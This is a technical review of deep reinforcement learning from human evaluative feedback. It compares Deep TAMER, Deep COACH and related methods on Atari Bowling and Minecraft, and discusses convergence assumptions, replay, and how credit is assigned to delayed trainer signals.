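Bowling suits a human trainer unusually well. Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) explain in *FRESH* why the game is hard for an agent that learns from the score. When a player knocks down all the pins with one ball, the game adds the points only at the end of the next turn, along with that turn's points. An agent therefore gets no immediate reward for its best throws, but a trainer who sees the pins fall can press "good" straight away.

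By the end of the 15-minute sessions, the nine agents' average score had passed both their trainers' average and the score of a professional game tester, a common human benchmark in Atari research. Warnell and colleagues plot the scores on a graph, and Xiao and colleagues put Deep TAMER's average at around 180 and its highest score at around 200.

Linear TAMER learned nothing useful in 15 minutes, and neither did Double DQN or A3C, two deep reinforcement learning methods that learn from the game score. Fifteen minutes is a poor test of Double DQN and A3C, because their designers intended them for much longer training. But they still played badly after 50 to 100 million steps, which is stronger evidence against them.

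Learning from demonstrations is a closer comparison because it also uses a person's time. For *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017), a person played five games of Bowling and scored between 89 and 149. One agent, DQfD, trained on the recordings and then practised with the task reward for up to 200 million steps. Another was trained only to copy the recorded actions.

| Player | Learned from | Average score |
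|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | Task reward | 70.5 |
| Copying agent | Demonstrations | 92.6 |
| DQfD | Demonstrations and task reward | 97.0 |
| Deep TAMER | 15 minutes of feedback | About 180 |

Neither of the agents that learned from demonstrations matched the best game it had been shown. A better demonstrator might have helped, and a better algorithm did. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports a score of 178 for Ape-X DQfD, a later method that combines demonstrations with the task reward. This is about the same as Deep TAMER's score, so an agent can learn to bowl well without evaluative feedback. The advantage of evaluative feedback here was that the agent needed less practice.

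### How good is better than human?

The three agents that didn't outscore their trainers roughly matched them. The learning curves were noisy, so an agent's standing depended partly on when the session stopped. Each trainer's own score came from only two games, with no time to practise playing. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues reports that "the agent was able to outperform humans". This is true of these trainers, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim about good players.

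The professional tester's score is a harder benchmark, though perhaps not by much. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call it a beginner's score and argue that it makes claims of superhuman play misleading. They propose using human world records instead. In the version of Bowling that Warnell and colleagues used, the maximum score is 270 because a player gets no extra balls after the tenth frame. Deep TAMER's average was two thirds of that. (*Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) lists a human record of 300, presumably from a version or setting that allows the extra balls.) On this evidence, Deep TAMER played better than a casual player but much worse than an expert.

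That is still a notable result for 15 minutes of button presses. A person who knows where the ball should go may struggle to release it at the right moment, while the agent can choose a new action 20 times a second without a reaction delay. This probably explains much of why the agents outplayed their trainers. It also suggests that this advantage will be largest in games where the right action is easy to recognize but hard to carry out.

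Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, Bowling, so it is less clear whether the method would do as well elsewhere. In each turn of Bowling, the player decides only where to stand, when to release the ball, and whether to make it curve. The outcome appears within seconds, and the next frame starts with the same pins in the same places, so a throw that worked once is worth repeating. A myopic agent can manage this if the trainer judges each part sensibly. In a task with hundreds of dependent decisions, the trainer would have to guide the agent through all of them. Other researchers have since tried Deep TAMER in Minecraft, and a version now exists for continuous actions such as steering angles.

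In the final version of their paper, Warnell and colleagues also report results for only one set of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as how often the agent learns from the buffer). The experiment therefore doesn't show how much better or worse other values might have worked.

A bigger gap is that the experiment did not test Deep TAMER's changes separately. Deep TAMER changed TAMER's model, loss and use of stored feedback, and added a pre-trained encoder. The experiment shows that the combination works on Bowling, but not which changes were responsible. The linear agent was at a severe disadvantage because it had to work from raw pixels. Giving a linear model the encoder's 100 numbers would have been a much better test of whether the head needs to be a neural network. If that model had done well, it would have shown that most of the improvement came from the autoencoder.

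There is indirect evidence that such details matter. FRESH, built by Xiao and colleagues, trains a network on people's judgements of recorded play and combines the network's predictions with the game score. It averaged 187 on Bowling, slightly more than Deep TAMER. When Xiao and colleagues reduced the feedback network's ten output branches to one, the average fell from above the human expert's to below it, and the scores varied a lot. The two systems differ too much to conclude from this that the same would happen in Deep TAMER.

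### Bowling without a trainer

Agents that learn only from the game score have since outscored Deep TAMER. *Agent57* (2020) reports scores of 251 for Agent57 and 260 for MuZero, against 161 for the average human. It also reports 162 ± 100 for a variant of another agent, R2D2, which suggests that the variant mastered the game in some runs and hardly learned it in others.

These agents needed a huge amount of play. Agent57 took 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos et al., 2022). The paper's own agent, MEME, needed 390 million.

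More recent results show that progress on Bowling has been uneven. In the table below, the scores after 10 million frames come from *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and those after 200 million come from Clark, Evers and Hare's *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025). All the agents learn from the task reward alone.

| Agent | After 10 million frames | After 200 million frames |
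|---|---|---|
| DQN | 29 | 30 |
| Rainbow | 44 | 43 |
| PPO | 51 | not reported |
| MR.Q | 59 | not reported |
| DreamerV3 | 101 | 250 |
| BTR | not reported | 47 |
| BTR with RISE | not reported | 31 |
| MEME | not reported | 265 |

Researchers don't all test Atari agents under the same conditions, so small differences between the columns mean little, but test conditions probably don't explain the large ones. With 10 million frames, hundreds of times as many as in a Deep TAMER session, the best of these agents still scored far below 180. With 200 million, DreamerV3 and MEME came close to a perfect game, while DQN and Rainbow scored no better than they had with 10 million.

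Doing well across Atari games doesn't guarantee doing well on Bowling either. Clark and colleagues report that RISE, a method for giving an agent a longer memory, improved performance across the Atari games by 35.6%. But adding it to BTR lowered the Bowling score from 47 to 31, compared with 23 for random play.

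## Deep COACH: using approval to change the policy directly

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses each feedback signal to change the policy directly, whereas TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to neural networks that act on raw images and called the result Deep COACH.

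### From the policy gradient to COACH

Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and θ the policy's adjustable parameters. A policy-gradient method changes θ in the direction that most quickly raises the expected total of discounted rewards. That direction is the average, over the states the agent visits and the actions it takes, of

∇log π(a|s) × Q(s, a)

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s, and the action value determines how large the change is. If all the action values are positive, every action the agent tries gets a push upwards, and the agent improves only because better actions get a harder push. Subtracting the state value V(s) removes this clutter. It leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities must sum to 1 and an equal push on every action cancels out. What remains is the advantage,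 and the update becomes

θ ← θ + α × ∇log π(a|s) × A(s, a)

where α is the step size. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the policy is the actor, and a second learner, the critic, estimates the advantage from the task reward. MacGlashan and colleagues put the trainer in the critic's place. In the form that Deep COACH uses, her signal f is −1, 0 or +1:

θ ← θ + α × ∇log π(a|s) × f

Suppose a policy stores one preference number per action and makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference. With three equally likely actions and a step size of 1, a "+1" from the trainer raises the probability of the action taken from 33% to 58%, leaving 21% for each of the others. A "−1" instead lowers it to 16% and raises the others to 42% each, since criticism doesn't indicate which of them would have been better. If the trainer gives no feedback, the probabilities stay the same.

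### What the guarantee assumes

The word "convergent" refers to a proof that these updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. It has two main conditions:

- The average feedback for an action equals its action value minus some amount that is the same for every action in that state. Advantages meet this condition.
- The agent draws its actions at random from its current policy, and so visits states as often as that policy would.

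The first condition concerns averages, so it tolerates random mistakes. Even a trainer with two buttons could meet it by pressing "good" twice as often for an action with twice the advantage. But MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the agent to know the exact advantage. In practice, she estimates the policy from what she sees.

Shah and colleagues restore the missing discount factor in E-COACH by multiplying the update at step t by γᵗ. With a discount factor of 0.99, the update at step 100 keeps 37% of its weight. They accept the argument that the original algorithm should converge under advantage feedback, but conclude that it does not necessarily reach an optimal policy.

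### The robot experiment

MacGlashan and colleagues also used COACH to train their wheeled robot, which used camera images to choose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers used a game controller to give it feedback of −1, +1 or +4. The robot learned five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in under two minutes.

For one of them, the trainer used a technique from animal training, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder and giving a +4 when it arrived. The robot then drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of the two that the trainer had built up from parts.

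This was a demonstration by a single trainer who had helped design COACH, and the researchers gave no success rates. They had designed the image features by hand around the colours of the two objects. Deep COACH replaces those features with a frozen encoder which, like Deep TAMER's, is pre-trained as an autoencoder. Feedback changes only the two small layers after the encoder, which have at most 30 hidden units.

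### One signal for several actions

Trainers often react to a short run of behaviour. COACH handles this with an eligibility trace, a running record of the parameter changes that would make recent actions more likely. At each step the agent shrinks the trace by a decay factor λ and adds the newest action:

e ← λe + ∇log π(a|s)

When a signal arrives, the agent multiplies it by the trace to get the update. Deep COACH uses λ = 0.35. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the changes that favour three successive actions, the trace develops as follows:

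| After action | Trace |
|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ |
| 2 | 0.35g₁ + g₂ |
| 3 | 0.35 × (0.35g₁ + g₂) + g₃ = 0.1225g₁ + 0.35g₂ + g₃ |

Suppose the agent took these actions in three different states, each with its own action preferences and three equally likely options. If the trainer then presses "good", an update with a step size of 1 raises the probabilities of the first, second and third actions from 33% to 36%, 42% and 58%, respectively.

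With this decay, the latest three actions receive about 96% of the total weight, though a trace can cover a longer history. The robot's trainer could vary the decay by choosing a different signal. A signal of +1 or −1 used a decay of 0.95, which halves an action's weight in just under half a second. The +4 signal used 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still had about 70% of its weight, and one large reward could reinforce the whole trip to the cylinder.

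A trainer who reported the advantage after every action would make the trace unnecessary, because an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. Shah and colleagues' proof implies that the trace would do no systematic harm either. If the agent samples its actions, the advantages of later actions average out to zero, so passing them back to an earlier action adds only noise. The trace is useful because real trainers are silent after most actions. But when a trainer praises the agent for correcting a mistake, the mistake also gets 35% of the praise.

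### Learning from each signal many times

Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH reuses signals, but its replay buffer holds windows of experience instead of single actions. A window starts after one signal and ends with the next. If a window contains more than ten actions, the agent keeps the last ten. For each action, the agent stores the state and the probability that the policy gave the action at the time.

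At every step, whether or not the trainer responds, the agent draws 16 windows at random. It uses the current network to compute a trace for each window, multiplies each trace by the signal that ended its window, and averages the results into one update. Arumugam and colleagues needed fewer than a hundred signals in their Minecraft tests. With so few signals, 500 steps of training would use each one about 80 times or more.

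The stored actions came from older versions of the policy, which creates a sampling problem. If an action had a probability of 20% then and has 40% now, the current policy would take it twice as often, so it should count double. Deep COACH therefore multiplies each new term in the trace by a ratio:

e ← λe + (π now / π then) × ∇log π(a|s)

The idea comes from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (Degris, White and Sutton, 2012), although that version multiplies the whole trace by each new ratio. The ratios can become very large. For example, an action that had a probability of 1% when it was stored and has 50% now would count 50 times. *Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) warns that occasional large ratios can make learning unstable, and proposes a cap. Deep COACH has no cap, but its next component probably keeps most of the ratios moderate.

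### Keeping the policy undecided

A policy that strongly favors one action is hard to correct. Suppose the trainer wants to stop an action that has a probability of 90%, with 5% for each of two alternatives. In the simple example with a step size of 1, it takes nine criticisms before another action becomes more likely. If the action starts at 99%, it takes about 70. Arumugam and colleagues saw this with linear COACH, which sometimes became "locked" into repeating one action whatever the trainer did.

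Their remedy is entropy regularisation. Entropy measures how undecided a policy is:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one is certain. Each update of Deep COACH includes a strong push towards higher entropy in the current state, with a coefficient of 1.5. Even if all 16 windows contain only praise for the same action in that state, the push balances the praise once the action's probability reaches about 60%, assuming the ratios are 1. If the three actions were equally likely when the trainer gave the praise, the ratios raise this to about 79%. In a real session the windows cover many states, so the policy should usually stay closer to uniform.

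The agent still behaves consistently, because it always takes the most probable action. If the probabilities are 36%, 32% and 32%, it takes the first action every time. In the simple example, a single criticism is enough to change its choice. Clear behaviour and a quick response to feedback also make the trainer less likely to give up in frustration.

### Where the design departs from the theory

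Always taking the most probable action breaks the second condition of the guarantee. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an agent acting at random would be too hard for a trainer to interpret. They also describe this choice as consistent with the original COACH, although the algorithm MacGlashan and colleagues published draws actions at random.

This problem also makes the ratios wrong. If the most probable action has a probability of 40%, Deep COACH records 0.4, even though the agent was certain to take it. If the probability later rises to 50%, Deep COACH computes a ratio of 1.25, but the true ratio is 0.5. The other actions had no chance of being taken, so the data contains no experience of them to reweight. Degris and colleagues' proof requires every action to have at least some minimum probability of being taken.

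It also becomes unclear what the trainer is judging. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, as the scripted dog does, that action has an advantage of zero, so a trainer who reported exact advantages could never correct the agent. Arumugam and colleagues describe feedback as a comparison with "the trainer's desired policy", which is closer to the label reading than to the advantage reading on which they base the update.

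Sampling would restore the condition, but with such strong entropy regularisation, an agent that gave its best action a probability of 60% would do something else 40% of the time, and the trainer could not train these mistakes away. So neither the greedy choice nor the high coefficient is easy to change without changing the other.

Replay raises a separate problem, because the trainer may have judged a stored action relative to a policy the agent no longer follows. In the earlier example, three actions were worth 10, 6 and 0. The poor agent took the middle action 10% of the time, and the trainer praised it because its advantage was +4.4. The better agent also takes it 10% of the time, but its advantage is now −3.6, so it deserves criticism. The ratio corrects for how often the agent would take the action now, but not for the standard by which the trainer judged it. Here the ratio is 0.1 /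 0.1 = 1, so the old praise still counts in full.

Old judgements can do harm when they are mixed with newer ones. If the trainer had reported exact advantages for all three actions at the early stage (+8.4, +4.4 and −1.6), the differences between them would still be right, and the guarantee allows for a constant error. But suppose the buffer holds the early +4.4 for the middle action and a late +0.4 for the best one. Replay then pushes harder towards the middle action. With signals of only +1 and −1, the two actions would tie.

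Replay also works against diminishing returns. The trainer can stop praising an action that the agent has adopted, but the agent keeps learning from her earlier presses. In Deep TAMER, replaying a signal moves a prediction towards a fixed number and has little effect once the prediction is right. A replayed "+1" in Deep COACH has no such target, so only the entropy term and new criticism limit how probable the action becomes. Arumugam and colleagues attribute their Minecraft agent's brief lapses to updates from the buffer, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

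The convergence guarantee therefore doesn't carry over to Deep COACH. Sampling from the policy and removing the buffer would not fully restore it, because the entropy term changes the objective to also favor randomness in the policy. Degris and colleagues' proof doesn't apply either. It covers only traces with no memory (λ = 0), and a later correction limits the theory to policies with separate parameters for each state, which excludes neural networks.

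Deep COACH may still work, but the evidence has to come from experiments. These compared the complete algorithm with linear COACH and Deep TAMER after what Arumugam and colleagues call "prolonged but informal tuning". Such comparisons can't show how much the buffer, the ratios or the entropy term contributed.

### Later variants

A simple way to limit the influence of old judgements is to discard them. In D-COACH, a different algorithm despite its name, a person tells a robot to adjust its action in some direction. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that these corrections are relative to what the robot did at the time, so old ones can move the policy the wrong way. D-COACH therefore keeps only a small buffer of recent feedback, while Arumugam and colleagues set no limit on Deep COACH's buffer. A small one might work there too, although the agent would then learn less from each signal.

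Li, Das and Taylor (2024) extended Deep COACH in *CANDERE-COACH* to handle trainers who make mistakes. They used a scripted trainer that praised the action an expert policy would take, criticised any other, and reversed a fixed share of its signals at random. On Cart Pole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, Deep COACH eventually learned with 40% of the signals wrong when feedback was unlimited. When noisy feedback was limited, its performance deteriorated during training. Replay plausibly carries this risk, because the agent learns from the same wrong signals repeatedly.

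CANDERE-COACH adds a classifier, a network that predicts whether the trainer would approve of an action. The classifier first learns from a small set of correct signals, around 25 to 40 in the Cart Pole tests. During training, the agent keeps the signals that best match the classifier's predictions, reverses some of those that match worst, and learns from both groups. With 30% of signals wrong, CANDERE-COACH beat Deep COACH on Cart Pole, on a task of finding a key and opening a door, and on a simulated moon landing. With 40% wrong, it still beat Deep COACH but no longer reached the score that counts as a successful landing.

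These results depend on knowing the share of wrong signals in advance, and on each action in a given state having one correct label throughout training. The second assumption contradicts the idea that led to COACH, that a trainer's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. If a trainer praises an action as progress and later criticises it, the classifier may label the criticism as a mistake, and the agent may then reverse it to praise. Li and colleagues left a study with human trainers to future work.

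## Matching a delayed signal to the right action

A trainer who presses "good" is judging something the agent did a moment ago, and the agent has taken more actions since. The Bowling agent takes 20 actions a second, so a trainer who takes half a second to react is ten actions late, and one who waits two to four seconds to see how many pins fall is 40 to 80 actions late. Credit assignment means deciding which of those actions the signal refers to.

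Knox and Stone point out that this is easier than the usual problem in reinforcement learning, where a reward at the end of a game could depend on any action since the start. An attentive trainer responds soon after the behaviour, so the agent only has to search the last few seconds. In their experience, trainers can label single actions if several seconds pass between them, but not if the agent takes several per second. Slowing the agent down can help, so Arumugam and colleagues ran Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed to give trainers time to react. But this can change the nature of the task, and it isn't possible with some physical systems, such as a helicopter in flight.

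### Weighting actions by an assumed delay

Deep TAMER starts from a guess about how late trainers are, in the form of a probability distribution over delays, f. Suppose the agent takes an action between times t₁ and t₂, and a signal arrives at time T. If the signal refers to that action, the delay must lie between T − t₂ and T − t₁. The action's weight is the probability of a delay in that range:

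w = ∫ f(t) dt, from t = T − t₂ to t = T − t₁

This is the weight w in Deep TAMER's loss.

Warnell and colleagues assume that every delay from 0.2 to 4 seconds is equally likely. The density is then 1/3.8, or about 0.26 per second, and an action lasting 0.05 seconds has a weight of about 0.013. One press of the button spreads evenly over 3.8 / 0.05 = 76 actions. The last 0.2 seconds get no weight, presumably because nobody could have reacted to them yet. (Warnell and colleagues give this lower limit as 0.2 seconds when they define the method and as 0.28 when they report their test of it. The discrepancy affects only one or two actions per signal.)

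*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* had suggested a Gamma distribution with a shape of 2.0 and a scale of 0.28, which is

f(t) = t × e^(−t/0.28) / 0.28²

It peaks at 0.28 seconds, has an average of 0.56 seconds and then falls away quickly. The two guesses divide the credit for a signal very differently:

| Time before the signal | Share of weight, uniform | Share of weight, Gamma |
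|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 s | 0% | 16% |
| 0.2 to 1 s | 21% | 71% |
| 1 to 2 s | 26% | 12% |
| 2 to 4 s | 53% | 0.6% |

Three seconds before the feedback, the Gamma density is about 0.00085 per second, roughly 1/300 of the uniform density. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, notes that the calculation gives the right probability when the assumed distribution is accurate, so the weights depend on how good that assumption is.

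### The test on Bowling

Warnell and colleagues compared the two distributions in Bowling, with nine trainers using the uniform one and eight using the Gamma. The uniform distribution produced better agents. They attribute this to trainers tending to wait for the pins to fall, which usually put two to four seconds between the throw or spin and the signal. As the table shows, the uniform distribution puts about half its weight on that period and the Gamma almost none. The Gamma puts 87% of its weight on the last second, when the agent can usually no longer affect the result, so a model trained with it mostly learns about the buttons the agent happened to press while the pins were falling.

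This was a small study, and Warnell and colleagues report no significance test. A few unusually good trainers could have shifted either group's average. The result is still fairly convincing, because a distribution that nearly ignores the decisive actions ought to do badly. But it doesn't show that the uniform distribution is a good choice, since that distribution also puts nearly half its weight on the last two seconds. A distribution limited to delays of two to four seconds might have worked better, but trainers' time was scarce and the researchers tested no others.

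A Gamma distribution with a mean of half a second may reasonably describe how long people take to react, but the Bowling trainers were choosing when to react, and that choice depends on the task. Someone teaching a robot to stay on a path can object as soon as it swerves, whereas a throw is hard to judge before it lands.

Findings differ on how much the assumed delay affects performance. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which a small change to the assumed timing greatly affected performance, and recommends adapting the delay to the user's level of knowledge. Poole and Lee (2026), in *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, found a much smaller effect. They had a person judge replays of recorded attempts at a navigation task, then used the judgements to train an agent that imitates demonstrations. With credit windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds,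 the agent reached the goal in 69%, 71% and 76% of evaluations. Individual results varied so much that these differences could easily be due to chance. The task may also have made precise timing less important. An agent following a long straight boundary does much the same thing for a second or more, so a signal matched to an action half a second too early or late still applies to the right kind of behaviour.

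### When the windows of opposite signals overlap

A wide window avoids missing the right action, but it also includes many wrong ones. With one signal every 1.25 seconds and a 3.8-second window, a typical Bowling action receives credit from about three signals. This does little harm when the signals agree, but if the trainer praises one action and criticises the next, each action receives both the praise and the criticism.

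Suppose an agent turns left for a second, then right for a second, and keeps alternating. The trainer wants it to turn right. She presses "bad" at the end of each left turn and "good" at the end of each right turn. Suppose also that the agent uses a uniform window of 0.2 to 2 seconds and cannot tell the situations apart. Each signal then covers 0.8 seconds of the turn she meant and a full second of the opposite turn before it. The average signal for turning left is

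(0.8 × (−1) + 1 × (+1)) / 1.8 ≈ +0.11

and for turning right it is −0.11. The agent has learned to prefer the wrong turn, although the trainer made no mistakes. If it then keeps turning left, she will keep pressing "bad" until it switches to right, and the confusion can start again. Arumugam and colleagues saw looping of this kind when they ran Deep TAMER in Minecraft with the same window, and blamed overlapping windows combined with opposite rotations.

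The Gamma distribution would have handled this case well. It puts most of each signal's weight on the latest second, so left would average about −0.75 and right about +0.75. This distribution did worse than the alternative in Bowling but would do better here, so a single setting is unlikely to suit every task.

### Assuming one fixed delay

A simpler approach is to assume that every signal has the same delay and pair it with the action the agent took that long ago. COACH and Deep COACH do this, then use an eligibility trace to pass some of the credit to earlier actions.

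| Method | Task | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| COACH | Wheeled robot | 6 steps (0.2 s) |
| Deep COACH | Minecraft | 1 step (just over 1 s) |
| GUIDE | Bowling | 2 s |
| GUIDE | Maze games | 1 s |
| Deep TAMER | Bowling | 0.2 to 4 s, equally likely |
| Deep TAMER, run by Arumugam and colleagues | Minecraft | 0.2 to 2 s, equally likely |
| Deep TAMER, adapted for comparison with GUIDE | Maze games | 0.2 to 1 s, equally likely |

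The Deep COACH figure is a little uncertain, because Arumugam and colleagues also mention four actions per second, or a quarter of a second per step. But they describe hundreds of steps as taking 10 to 15 minutes, which fits steps of more than a second much better. The trace gives limited protection against a wrong guess about the trainer's reaction time. If she reacts more slowly than assumed, the action she meant still gets some of the credit, but if she reacts faster, it gets none from that signal.

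Zhang and colleagues argue that GUIDE can use a constant delay because its trainers score every step with a mouse. A trainer pressing a button chooses when to respond and may put it off. The position of a mouse follows her opinion more continuously, so it more plausibly trails the agent's behaviour by a steady amount. They also object to credit windows because researchers have chosen inconsistent values for them, as the table shows. But GUIDE needed two values of its own, which Zhang and colleagues chose by trying out the tasks themselves before any of the 50 recruited trainers took part.

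There is some evidence that a single delay didn't suit all 50 trainers. Those who scored better on a reflex test ended up with better agents in 1v1 Hide-and-Seek, the fastest-changing of the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that quicker responses matched the agent's actions better. The correlation isn't conclusive, because trainers with better reflexes may also have been more alert. But the researchers had measured each trainer's reflexes before the session, so they could have tested a separate delay for each trainer.

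### Random delays and missing signals

People's response times depend on their concentration and on how complicated the situation is, so *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) rejects the idea of a constant delay. Its simulated trainer judges whether each move in an 8 by 8 maze brings the agent closer to the goal. The feedback arrives immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The agent isn't given these probabilities and treats all three delays as equally likely. Arakawa and colleagues also made the trainer skip feedback at random, and varied how often.

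Delay most clearly harmed an agent that ignored it and added each signal to the task reward of the current step. This agent learned faster than one with no trainer when signals arrived immediately, but delay removed that benefit. In a maze, for example, an agent may step towards the goal and then away from it, so praise for the first step can arrive one step late and reward the second.

Agents that allowed for a random delay could still learn from the trainer, even though they assumed the wrong probabilities for that delay. This is encouraging, but the error was small. The true delay averaged 0.8 steps and the assumed delay averaged 1 step, and the assumed distribution included every delay that could occur. The Gamma distribution in Bowling was wrong by several seconds. Rarer signals slowed every method that used them, and Deep TAMER, which learns only from them, did particularly badly.

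### Can an agent learn the delay?

Most newer methods still fix the delay in advance. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which studies spoken feedback, weights recent actions by a Gamma density, much as TAMER does. Poole and Lee set their window by hand. *Pref-GUIDE* compares scores given within five seconds of each other, but this doesn't correct a delay. If every score is a second late, both scores in a comparison are matched to the wrong moments.

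Another option is to shorten the delay by reading feedback from brain signals. When people notice an error, their brains produce an involuntary electrical response that electrodes on the scalp can detect. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes such signals as low-latency feedback that requires no button press, although many earlier systems needed calibration for each user. Using them doesn't remove the wait for an outcome, because a person watching a bowling ball doesn't know that the throw was bad until the ball misses.

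The closest approach to learning the delay comes from work on human takeovers. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car and take the controls when it drove badly. People often took over late, either because they didn't react in time or because they saw a small mistake and waited to see whether the car would recover. An agent that only copies what the person does after taking over learns to brake in front of an obstacle, but may not learn to avoid drifting towards it.

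Their method, LfDI, trains a network to predict a cost for each action, using the 30 steps before a takeover. It doesn't assume that all 30 were bad. Zhu and colleagues tried that assumption with an older method and it performed poorly, probably because the window contained both good and bad driving. The person instead rates how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale:

1. The car has made a minor mistake.
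2. It has made a serious one, such as an error that would cause a crash within ten steps.
3. It will crash or leave the road unless the person acts immediately.
4. It is too late to prevent this.

LfDI then compares stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should have a higher total cost than one that didn't, provided that the supervisor was at least as tolerant during the takeover stretch as during the other. Otherwise the comparison could be wrong, because a distracted supervisor may let terrible driving continue while an alert one interrupts driving that is only slightly imperfect. The network learns the costs of single actions from many such comparisons. Steady driving appears in both kinds of stretch and can't explain the difference, so the network should assign most of the cost to actions that occur mainly before takeovers. A further training term makes the network assign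 higher costs to larger deviations from the expert's actions. Without this term, 99% of highway drives ended in a crash or off the road.

On the highway, 34% of drives with the full method ended this way, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger, which only imitates the person's actions. Part of the gain came from extra unsupervised drives; without them, the figure was 50%. The benefit was smaller on a roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%).

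Zhu and colleagues also measured the effect of delay by training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a simulated expert controlling a humanoid body. The average reward was 4,165 when the expert intervened early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

LfDI learns which actions to blame, but a person still has to say how late their signal was. Zhu and colleagues leave automatic estimation of the delay to future work. The estimate might not need to be very precise. When they replaced people's own ratings in the highway task with the tolerance level the researchers had requested in advance, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%, still well below HG-DAgger's 85%.

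## Comparisons in Minecraft

Most of the evidence for Deep TAMER comes from Bowling, where the screen shows the whole lane from a fixed viewpoint. Minecraft is closer to what a robot faces. The player walks around a three-dimensional world of blocks and sees it in the first person, so objects leave the image when the player turns away. The game also has no single goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that an agent therefore has to work through a hierarchy of smaller goals, and that rewards are extremely sparse. This makes Minecraft hard for ordinary reinforcement learning, but the game suits research on human feedback because researchers can set tasks that it does not score.

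Two platforms connect agents to the game. Project Malmo, which Microsoft released in 2016, lets researchers build small worlds inside Minecraft and control how fast the game runs. MineRL, from 2019, combines recordings of human play with an interface that lets agents play from the screen image. In MineRL's best-known early competition, agents had to obtain a diamond. According to *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), that contest had a known task reward and measured how well agents learned from limited practice.

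### Deep COACH against Deep TAMER

Arumugam and colleagues used Malmo to compare linear COACH, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER in a 10 by 10 room with a gold block in the middle. The agent received colour images of 84 × 84 pixels and could move forward, rotate left or rotate right. It continued each action until its next decision. All the agents used the same frozen encoder, pre-trained on 10,000 images from random play. The researchers ran the game at a fifth of its normal speed, so a 15-minute session covered three minutes of game time.

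In the first task, goal navigation, the agent started at a random position and had to reach the gold block. It earned 200 points for arriving and lost 1 point per step. An agent that arrived after 20 steps scored about 180, and one that had not arrived after 200 steps scored −200. The researchers used this score only to measure progress. It was hidden from the agents, which learned entirely from the trainer's signals.

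Each algorithm had five runs. All the agents behaved erratically for the first few episodes. After that, both deep agents reached the block consistently, while Linear COACH reached it in some episodes and failed completely in others. Deep TAMER needed many feedback signals before its behaviour changed.

In the second task, perimeter patrol, the agent had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. People can easily recognise this behaviour, but it is awkward to reward with a formula. If the formula rewarded the agent for being in a corner and penalised it for crossing the middle, the agent would learn to stand in one corner and collect points forever. Arumugam and colleagues therefore used two measurements instead of a score. They measured the agent's distance from the centre of the room, which should stay fairly steady, and its angle around the centre relative to its starting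 point, which should repeat regularly with every lap.

Each algorithm had three runs of 500 steps. At first, all the agents cut across the room or lingered in corners. All eventually kept a fairly steady distance from the centre, but only Deep COACH's angle showed regular laps. Deep TAMER circled with frequent stops and sometimes got stuck turning back and forth, which Arumugam and colleagues attribute to its overlapping credit windows. Linear COACH showed little regularity.

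Both deep agents also forgot things they had learned. Late in the session, Deep COACH sometimes walked through the middle of the room, but it almost always corrected itself after a few more updates. In some Deep TAMER runs the agent never recovered.

Deep COACH learned each task from fewer than 100 feedback signals in 10 to 15 minutes. By the end of the patrol sessions, its trainers had almost stopped giving feedback because the agent was doing what they wanted.

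### How much weight the trial can bear

Both trainers had co-written the paper that introduced Deep COACH. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to show what the approach could do, not that most users would succeed with it. The trainers left several hours between trials and did a warm-up run before each reported trial. This may have reduced carry-over between runs, but the trainers still knew which algorithm they were training and what sort of feedback it needed.

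The authors also gave unusual feedback. Early on, they mostly criticized Deep COACH, and it needed relatively little praise. Most trainers in earlier studies mostly gave praise. The authors knew that a few criticisms can be enough to change what Deep COACH does, and a trainer who mostly praises might have got worse results.

Arumugam and colleagues take the decline in feedback to Deep COACH as a sign that the trainers were judging the agent relative to its current policy. This is weak evidence, because feedback to Deep TAMER declined too, and any trainer who only responds to mistakes will give less feedback as the agent improves.

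Deep TAMER's settings, which suited a faster game, may also have hurt its performance in Minecraft. In both Bowling and Minecraft, it learned from stored signals at every tenth step. The Bowling agent took 20 steps a second, so it made about 1,800 of these updates in 15 minutes. The Minecraft agent made only 50 in a 500-step patrol run, while Deep COACH, with the same learning rate, learned from its buffer at every step and made up to 500. Deep TAMER also made an update whenever a new signal arrived, but having fewer updates from stored signals could still explain much of its slow response, regardless of whether treating feedback as a value is a good approach.

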